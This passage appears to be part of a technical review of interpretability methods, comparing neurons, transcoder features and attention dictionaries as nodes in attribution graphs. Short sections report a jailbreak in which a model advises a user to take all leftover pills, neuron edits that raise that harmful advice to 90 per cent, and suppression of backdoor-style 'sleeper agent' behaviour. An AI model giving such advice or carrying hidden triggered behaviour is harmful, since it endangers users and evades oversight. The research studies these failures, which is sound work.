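These figures are consistent with the agreement circuits of 200 neurons, because those circuits only have to preserve a preference between two verb forms, while the loss depends on every prediction in ordinary text. The figures suggest that neurons will give small graphs only for narrow behaviours.

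In the other November study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) evaluated neurons mainly by what they write. They interpreted the neurons' write vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates directions into likely output tokens. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why the definition matters. It promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has a single function if judged by its output, but mixes religion with computer security if judged by the texts that activate it. Its automatic description is based on those texts and doesn't mention "John".

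An analyst who labelled this node "say John" would understand its outgoing edges but not its incoming ones, which would come from different concepts on the two prompts. Shone and Dunlap's definition leaves out this variety of inputs. The definition also depends on the lens, which handles multi-token concepts and early layers poorly. The low rate of mixed outputs therefore does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have a single label that explains both their inputs and outputs.

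Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong generally requires changing many of them. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A graph of one recalled fact might therefore be readable but large. But neurons kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved their outputs to other layers, which would make it easier to group neurons from different layers into one node.

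Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as practical tools in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results show that single neurons can be useful without training, but the experiments did not test connections between neurons.

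### Was superposition misdiagnosed?

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer model rated for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread such evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs.

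Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the first and last patterns would think the neuron combined unrelated things.

If superposition is the cause, unrelated concepts in a network with too few neurons should share neurons because they rarely occur together, whereas if neurons generalise, each should cover a broader category. Cammarata trained versions of an improved image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader categories in the smaller ones, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original model, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in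 a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data.

This is good evidence that poor architecture caused much of the confusion in that image model. The evidence for language models is less settled. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

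Ignoring weak activations could also hide superposition. If a feature were spread evenly over 100 neurons, it might never be among the strongest activations of any of them, so a study of strong activations would miss it. In the ablation by Tigges and colleagues, removing most weak activations raised the loss only slightly, which limits how much such features can matter on average. But they could still matter for rare behaviours, which have little effect on an average over ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, random text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

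Readable neurons would not refute superposition in general. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from whether single neurons have short descriptions. Toy networks with known features learn to use superposition when the features are sparse, and Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons without superposition.

A network might also use superposition in some places and not in others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that a method for splitting the weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

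On this view, neurons could be good nodes even if the connections between them were hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) sharing a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. They would therefore interfere with each other much as transcoder features do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that even a perfect set of features would have this problem. An attribution graph for one prompt avoids some of the interference by leaving out inactive neurons, but a description of the whole model would not.

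### Grouping neurons into readable nodes

A list of 257 neurons is too long to explain a model's answer to one short question, and choosing 23 by hand makes the result depend on who chooses. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping. For each prompt, it gives every neuron an input profile, which records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and an output profile, which records how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits.

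These profiles include distant effects that a list of activating texts can miss. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position than the prediction more than half the time.

ADAG decides whether two neurons belong together by computing the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, replacing negative values with zero, and taking the harmonic mean of the two. If the similarities are 0.9 for the inputs and 0.1 for the outputs, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. If the output similarity is negative, the score is zero, so ADAG tends to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. ADAG then averages the scores over the prompts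 on which both neurons appear and divides the neurons into clusters.

Language models then describe each cluster and predict its profiles from the description. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions predicted input profiles about as well as an expert's descriptions (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and output profiles better (0.81 compared with 0.65).

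The clusters recovered much of the Dallas mechanism without manual selection. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Most other clusters had little effect when switched off alone.

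Arora and colleagues also tried ADAG on a jailbreak in which a hurried user asks which of five leftover pills to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its answers. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous", a word in the user's complaint, raised it to 90 per cent. But switching off the "pills" neurons also increased the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent.

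A cluster can have a strong effect and still have a misleading label. Switching off a cluster labeled "urgent medication reminders" eliminated the harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues think that this cluster handles instruction-following in general. The clusters are also poorly separated. On the capitals questions, their average silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means clearly separate and 0 means overlapping. An analyst still has to choose the number of clusters, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the jailbreak, and a different number would merge or split some steps in the graph.

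## How much of a transcoder is made of neurons the model already has?

When an analyst traces the same prompt once with transcoder features and once with neurons, many nodes in one graph have counterparts in the other that activate most strongly on similar examples, promote the same tokens and have similar connections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, October 2026) found that in the later layers of most models studied, about half of the active transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. It is less clear what the other features represent.

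### Two features from one neuron

A gated neuron's read vector changes with the input, because RelP mixes the neuron's rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, $g$ and $u$, in the ratio of $u^{\top}x$ to $g^{\top}x$. When the neuron is strongly active, this vector usually lies close to one of two directions. If $g^{\top}x$ and $u^{\top}x$ are both positive and about equal, it points along $g + u$. If $u^{\top}x$ is negative and about the same size as $g^{\top}x$, the activation is negative and the vector points along $u - g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat the neuron's two poles as separate features:

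| Pole | Activation | Approximate read vector | Write vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $\max(a, 0)$ | $g + u$ | $w_{\text{down}}$ |
| Negative | $\max(-a, 0)$ | $g - u$ | $-w_{\text{down}}$ |

The negative pole's read vector is $g - u$ because moving in that direction makes the activation more negative.

Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$. On the input $(3, 3)$, RelP's read vector is $(1.43, 1.43)$, which points exactly along $g + u$. On $(3, 1)$ it is $(0.48, 1.43)$, which still has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with $g + u$. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, strong activations mostly had a positive gate input, and the up input was positive about as often as negative. Individual neurons can favor one sign. Shone and Dunlap note that the gate of their "John" neuron opens only for negative activations, so the neuron promotes "John" through its negative pole.

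To make the MLP sparse, Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the $k$ strongest poles at each token position, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. A fixed threshold would not work equally well in every layer, because activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. The pruned MLP works like a TopK transcoder whose decoder is the down projection. It is narrow, with 20,480 poles in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, compared with 262,144 features in the public Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer.

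### Counting the copies

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose read and write vectors each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the measurement, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. In most of the 13 public transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, these features form a separate cluster, which can't be due to chance. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, even the best of 20,480 random matches would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

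A neuron's activation usually predicts when its neuron feature fires. The median AUC is at least 0.977, where AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't. Neuron features are more selective than their neurons, and in one layer they fired about a third as often. The match is weaker near the lower cut-off. Among pairs with closely matching write vectors, the median AUC was about 0.98 when the read vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.85, but only about 0.66 when it was 0.5 to 0.7. This supports the stricter cut-off, although the lower range contained only 15 pairs.

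The table gives the share of neuron features in the lower-L0 Gemma Scope transcoders, using the 0.6 cut-off. The first two columns of figures describe one layer, two thirds of the way through each model. The last two describe attribution graphs pruned to 25 features per token position.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of graph nodes, first third of layers | Share of graph nodes, last third of layers |
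|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 16% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 15% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 15% | 72% |

Neuron features account for such a large share of activations because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The steady rise from 57.9 to 82.8 per cent depends on the layer and cut-off chosen. With a cut-off of 0.7, neuron features' average share of activations over the second half of the layers is 48, 53, 43 and 55 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest. Over the first half it is 27, 22, 12 and 22 per cent.

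Shabalin and Piotrowski also built up to 200 graphs with each of nine transcoders. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes for eight of the transcoders and about 38 per cent for the other, a Llama 3.2 1B transcoder. In the first third, they made up at most 33 per cent, and stricter pruning usually lowered the share. An analyst who switches from transcoder features to neurons would therefore find familiar nodes mainly in the later layers of a graph.

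### Testing the other features

A transcoder might still be worth training if its other features captured something that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in three ways, mostly at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. An active feature with read vector $r$ and write vector $w$ contributes $w r^{\top}$ to the transcoder's Jacobian. They summed these contributions and measured the cosine similarity between the sum and the MLP's Jacobian. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while the other features scored only about 0.05.

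Merging several neurons into one feature would not by itself explain the low score. If the neurons are perpendicular, equally strong and all active, a feature that adds them together gets the same score as any one of them. Like any test based on derivatives, this one does not show the effect of switching the features off.

They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed, repeating the test that Paulo and Belrose applied to SAEs. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.7 on both the read and the write side. In a dictionary of about 262,000 features, about 20,400 recurred, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 recurred, slightly more than the layer's 20,480 poles.

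Finally, they compared the trained read vectors with their random starting values. The read vectors of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their starting vectors. For the other features in the TopK transcoders, the median cosine similarity with the starting vector was 0.48, so their weights still partly reflected the random start.

The last two results are much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, which include most of the public ones in the study. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 JumpReLU features recurred in the second run, although the dictionary contained only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 recurring features therefore match no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. In the only JumpReLU run whose starting weights they had saved, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their starting vectors, whether or not they resembled neurons.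 The breakdown of the Jacobian covers only JumpReLU transcoders, so no single type of transcoder has shown all three results.

Initialization can also determine which dictionary the transcoder learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started every read vector near a neuron pole, the share of features whose read vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. In a version with 32 active features, reconstruction error (FVU) rose only from 0.195 to 0.209, and KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Very different dictionaries can therefore describe this layer about equally well.

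In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers were less like neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model. But a feature that combines the work of several layers would be unlikely to match a single neuron even if it were faithful.

### A mixed scorecard

Neither kind of node does better on every test:

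| Test | Better result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence after replacing the MLPs | Neurons | Requires a trained linear correction |
| Reconstruction error | Transcoders | Further corrections to the neurons narrow the gap |
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks | Neurons | Higher average score for every model and transcoder compared |
| Features for two-word phrases | Transcoders | Matches for 75.6% of phrases in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0% for neurons |
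| Sorting test | Depends on the examples | About equal on the strongest activations; transcoders do better across the full range |
| Replacement score at an L0 of 10 to 100 | Depends on the transcoder | Gemma Scope scores higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders do not |

The pruned neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence only after extra training. Pruning to 128 poles or fewer removes most of a layer's neurons, since the neuron count that inneratom-ai reports for the largest Gemma 3 model works out to about 4,600 per layer. In Gemma 3 4B, pruning the MLPs alone left an FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore multiplied each layer's pruned output by a trained matrix, which brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders. But they trained this matrix partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the public transcoders no such tuning.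 The result shows that a few strong neurons carry enough information to reproduce most predictions, but not that neurons would win if both methods had the same training.

The results for two-word phrases cast some doubt on the neurons' lead in sparse probing. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases, such as "social security", and classifiers that used neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase, so a neuron can help a classifier separate the test sentences without representing the phrase. The same may be true of some of the 113 other tasks.

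Transcoders differ in how many of these phrases they learn. In Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder had matching features for 2.6 per cent of the phrases, while one trained with nested groups of features, as in a Matryoshka SAE, had matching features for 21.7 per cent. Neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched 20.1 per cent, perhaps because such a model has many more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against training transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. A layer with 131,584 neurons has 263,168 poles, so a typical dictionary of 262,144 features has slightly less than one feature per pole.

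A neuron graph can also lead to a useful edit despite a lower replacement score. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the chat version of Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it its answers were wrong. Many of its replies then expressed distress. They computed a steering vector for this change, added it to a short prompt, and traced its effects through the neurons. Claude Haiku selected 41 neurons that seemed relevant to emotion, including one for apologies and one for guilt and regret.

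When the researchers multiplied these neurons' write vectors by −4, the share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 fell from 66 to 31 per cent. Scores on two general benchmarks did not change. The experiment shows that neuron graphs can be used to find neurons that affect this behaviour, but the researchers did not compare the results with a transcoder graph and reported no control in which they edited other neurons.

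### Are the unstable features artefacts?

Features that match no neuron and don't recur between training runs may be artefacts of training. They would improve the reconstruction without following the MLP's computation, and their directions would depend partly on the random initialization. This fits Linsefors's argument that MLP neurons are not in superposition, which would leave a transcoder little to separate. Features with readable labels could still be artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still scored well on automated interpretability, but few recurred between runs.

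Alternatively, the features may describe real structure that a dictionary can divide in several ways. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of an ordinary GPT-2 and found that about 10 per cent of features were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of the other runs. The space spanned by one run's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

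They reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 100 known features, 80 of which had their own directions and 20 of which shared a plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs partly agreed on the plane itself. This supports the idea that a dictionary can find real structure without finding the same features each time. But the evidence comes from SAEs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not look for shared subspaces in their transcoders.

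One transcoder feature does seem to combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active in layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has features whose strongest examples contain only "red". A weighted sum of four neurons approximates the write vector of one such feature with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. This feature would make a clearer node than any of the three neurons, but it is only one case.

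An experiment on arithmetic is harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same subspace, 63 of them closely aligned with those neurons. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent, so the 24 seem to matter when the other 63 are also removed.

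Comparing weights can also miss neurons that a dictionary represents indirectly, because a feature that matches no neuron may still help to represent one. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, whose neurons are known. An MLP of the same width copied only 72.6 per cent of them. One a quarter as wide copied about 9 per cent and preserved the output signal of another 7 per cent through combinations of other neurons.

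One could test the two explanations by training many transcoders on one MLP, setting aside the neuron features, and grouping the unstable features that fire in similar contexts. If these features describe real structure, the subspaces the groups span should agree between runs more than they do for an MLP with random weights, and matching groups should add nearly the same vector to the output on each token, even when their individual features differ. If the features are artefacts, the subspaces should agree no more than they do for the random MLP.

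Agreement between runs alone would not show that the model uses the structure, because every run learns to reconstruct the same outputs. The experimenter would also have to remove each group's shared contribution from the real MLP's output and compare the effect on later layers with the effect of removing a random part of the same size. A consistently larger effect would show that the model uses the structure. An analyst could then represent the group as one node, whose edges should depend much less on the random seed.

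## How can attention features and other kinds of node share one graph?

Attribution graphs made only of MLP features treat attention patterns as fixed. They show what a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The MLP-only graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, but it doesn't show how the model selected that token over the others.

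To fill this gap, an analyst needs features for attention as well as for MLPs. But when these are combined in one graph, nodes from different sources may represent the same activity.

### Why a head attends where it does

Before a head assigns its attention weights, it computes a score for every pair of positions. The score is a product of the residual stream at the query position, $x_t$, and the stream at the key position, $x_s$. If an SAE splits the two streams into features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and write vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$, then

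$$S_{ts} = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with offsets and errors},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. This leaves out the position-dependent rotations that many models apply.

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each stream when the other is fixed, so each term depends on a pair of features. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the fixed factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Switching off either feature removes all 3, so their separate effects add up to 6. An analyst could credit each feature with half, as RelP does for the two factors in a gated MLP, but this would hide the fact that the pair contributes nothing unless both features are active.

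For the "Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and, separately, to the names of aunts and uncles. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in selected heads, between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's total, and left the rest of the computation alone. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

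In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to features on "banana", and the small differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ. The answer depends instead on which heads attend to "banana". One set does so when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed "Yes" to "No".

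Feature pairs can also lower attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1 per cent when a preceding statement suggested that the user intended harm. Harm-detection features in the keys combined with refusal features in the queries to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

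A position's attention weight depends on the scores at other positions as well as its own, because the weights must sum to 1. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's share falls to half, although its own feature pairs have not changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, but they have to search by hand for the other positions that matter.

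Other researchers split attention differently. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find low-dimensional parts of the query-key space without training a dictionary. A head's score is high when the query and key align within one of these parts. Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, in *Feature-Resolved Attention*, divide attention into contributions from features and use these contributions for steering. In a small model trained on children's stories, they completely suppressed "sleeper agent" behaviour (unwanted behaviour that appears only after a trigger).

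### Which heads carry an edge

An explanation of a head's attention is useful in a graph only if the analyst knows which edges go through that head. Suppose three attention blocks with 12 heads each lie between two features. At each block, a path can go through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives $13^3 = 2{,}197$ routes, ignoring token positions. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of blocks between the features. Placing features at every layer limits each edge to one attention block, so the attention part of the edge is a sum over heads.

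One way to do this is to train an SAE on each attention block's output. If $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the weight with which head $h$ attends from position $t$ to position $s$, the edge from an earlier feature at $s$ into an attention feature at $t$ is

$$A = a\, \sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\; r^{\top} O_h V_h\, w ,$$

where $a$ and $w$ are the source's activation and write vector, $r$ is the attention feature's read vector, and $O_hV_h$ is the matrix through which the head moves information. Each term is one head's share. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied such SAEs to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and found that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and".

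Several heads often contribute to one attention feature. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign of attention superposition, in which one head does several jobs and one job is spread over several heads. They replace each attention block with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a large set of very small heads. The activation of one such unit at position $t$ is

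$$z_t = \sum_{s\le t} \alpha_{ts}\; v^{\top} x_s ,$$

with its own read vector $v$, and it writes $z_t$ times a fixed write vector. Only the units with the largest activations write anything. Training minimises the difference between the summed output and that of the original block.

For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, 128 of them active per token. This takes eight times as many parameters. Groups of 128 units share their query and key matrices, so a layer has only 256 separate attention patterns. On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

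In Pythia-160M, Lorsa units and attention SAE features had similar automated interpretability scores. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons, worse in three, and tied in the rest. The two methods differ more in what they keep of the original model. An attention SAE leaves the original heads in place, so an analyst can trace its features through them. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, so, like a transcoder, it might produce the right output through a different computation from the model's.

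### Replacing attention and MLPs together

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines Lorsa units with transcoder features in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on a public website for exploring features, lets anyone draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Its attention dictionaries have about 16,000 units per layer, 64 of them active at a time. Each attention unit appears as its own node, and selecting it shows the query and key features, alone and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention. The graph shows only the information the unit moved. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) gives a new graph of the Dallas prompt as an example. Neither page reports faithfulness scores, so it is unclear whether these graphs describe the model better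 than graphs with transcoders alone.

In November 2026, nuppal, in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, also set out to replace all of GPT-2's attention and MLP blocks, using separate transcoders for queries and keys, for values and for MLPs. At each layer, one dictionary describes the query position and another the key position. Their features have a separate write vector for each head $h$, and the reconstructed score is

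$$\hat S_{h,t,s} = \tfrac18\Big(b^Q_h + \sum_i a_i\, u^Q_{i,h}\Big)\cdot\Big(b^K_h + \sum_j b_j\, u^K_{j,h}\Big).$$

Between 10 and 20 features are active per token in each dictionary, with more in later layers. With 15 on each side, one head's score for one pair of positions involves 225 feature pairs, too many to draw. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains a mask to select a smaller set of pairs. It trains its dictionaries to reconstruct the attention pattern instead of the queries and keys, so they can leave out anything in those vectors that doesn't affect attention.

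With full replacement, reconstruction errors can accumulate over the layers until error nodes dominate the graph. This happened with both of the related designs that Kamath and colleagues tried, attention-output SAEs and multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions along learned combinations of the model's attention patterns. They chose SAEs on the residual stream instead, but error nodes still prevented them from tracing how the model recognises the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

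Changing the model can make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to attend sparsely and built graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Covering 90 per cent of the attention effect behind an edge took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, these graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original.

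### Counting every path once

Neurons, attention units, transcoder features and SAE features can all share a graph if each node has a defined site, activation, read rule and write vector. The site is the place in the model and the token position whose activity the node describes. At every site, the nodes' contributions, the offset and the error node must add up to the actual vector, with nothing counted twice.

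Suppose an MLP writes 3 units along some direction, all from one neuron, and the layer's transcoder has a feature that writes 2.8 of them. Either node alone describes the MLP's output well, but a graph that includes both counts 5.8 units. If the analyst computes the error node as the remainder, it is −2.8 and the total is 3 again, so checking the total won't reveal the double counting. Pruning the error node would then leave a graph with almost twice the real influence.

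The easiest way to avoid having two dictionaries describe the same output is to use one dictionary per component, as Ge and colleagues do in their mixed graph of SAEs and transcoders. An analyst could also use transcoder features in the early layers and neurons in the late ones, where many transcoder features copy neurons. However, this approach rules out combining transcoder features and neurons within a single MLP.

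A second dictionary can instead describe only the first one's error, as in the ensembles that Gadgil and colleagues trained. In the example, the transcoder leaves an error of 0.2, so the neuron's node may add only 0.2 of the 3 that the neuron actually writes, which makes the node hard to interpret. It would be better to start with the neurons. The analyst picks a few, subtracts what they write from the MLP's output, and trains a transcoder on the remainder. Because neurons' contributions add up exactly, each neuron is then either its own node or part of the remainder that the transcoder approximates. However, every new selection of neurons needs a new transcoder.

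Another option is to put the write vectors of the neurons and the transcoder features into one dictionary and let a sparse solver divide the output between them. If a neuron and a feature write in the same direction, a code with 1 unit from the neuron and 2 from the feature fits as well as one with 3 and 0, and both have the same L1 penalty. The division is therefore arbitrary, and the neuron's node no longer shows its real activation. The transcoder's direct link to the input is also lost, because the solver works from the MLP's output. Joint codes and transcoders trained around selected neurons are both mathematically possible, but they appear to be untested in circuit graphs.

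Residual-stream SAE features need different treatment because they describe everything that earlier components have written. If the SAE represents the neuron's 3 units as a feature with an activation of 3, counting both would wrongly give a later target 6. Every path therefore has to end at the SAE, and new paths start there. The neuron gets an edge to the SAE feature, the feature gets an edge to the target, and the analyst deletes the neuron's direct edge to the target. The SAE's error node must carry the rest of the stream to later targets.

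| Remedy | What the graph counts in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per component | Neuron 3, or feature 2.8 and error 0.2 | No mixing within a component |
| Second dictionary for the error | Feature 2.8, then 0.2 for the second dictionary | The order decides which node gets the credit |
| Joint sparse code | Any nonnegative split that adds up to 3 | Similar columns make the split unstable |
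| SAE features as checkpoints | Neuron 3 into the SAE feature, then 3 out of it | Paths through MLPs are nonlinear |

Kamath and colleagues place checkpoints at every layer to reduce errors, accepting that edges through the real MLPs may then hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

### A graph with three nodes

A small example with a neuron, an SAE feature and an error node shows how a checkpoint works. The neuron has an activation of 2 and the write vector $(1, 0.5)$. Nothing else writes to the residual stream, so the stream is $h = (2, 1)$. An SAE then reads the stream. Its only active feature has the read vector $(0.9, 0.1)$, the write vector $(1, 0)$ and no offset. A logit reads the stream along $(1, -0.5)$.

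The edge from the neuron to the SAE feature is $2 \times (0.9 + 0.05) = 1.9$, which is the feature's whole activation. The feature reconstructs the stream as $(1.9, 0)$, so the error node holds $(0.1, 1)$. The edges into the logit are

$$(1.9,\,0)\cdot(1,\,-0.5) = 1.9, \qquad (0.1,\,1)\cdot(1,\,-0.5) = -0.4 ,$$

and they add up to the correct logit, 1.5. A direct edge from the neuron to the logit would also have a weight of 1.5. Keeping it would double the total to 3.

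If the error node has no incoming edges, as in *circuit-tracer*, the neuron's only path to the logit has a strength of 1.9. The graph therefore predicts that removing the neuron lowers the logit by 1.9, but the true drop is 1.5, because removing the neuron also removes the error. An edge into the error node gives the neuron a second path with a strength of −0.4, so the predicted drop becomes 1.5, which is correct.

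All edges in a mixed graph also have to use the same scale. For SAE features, Kamath and colleagues ignore the encoder, read along the target's write vector and multiply by the target's activation. The first edge would be $2 \times 1.9 \times 1 = 3.8$ under that rule, instead of 1.9. Either rule can rank the inputs to one feature, but an analyst using one rule for neurons and the other for SAE features would be comparing different quantities.

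### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe detects a concept by taking the dot product of an activation with a learned direction. The probe can replace the logit at the end of a graph, with its direction as the read vector. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls this concept-targeted attribution and uses it with cross-layer transcoders to trace what makes a concept detectable in the residual stream. *circuit-tracer* also accepts directions as targets, according to its documentation. In the three-node example, a probe along $(0, 1)$ has a score of 1, all of it from the error node, which would show that the SAE has missed the concept.

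A probe that finds a concept doesn't show that the model uses it. To make the probe a source as well, the analyst must give it a write vector. The natural choice is the probe's own direction $p$, scaled to length one, which splits the stream into $(p^{\top}h)\,p$ and a remainder. The SAE features at the same site must then describe only the remainder, because any feature that overlaps with $p$ would count the same activity again.

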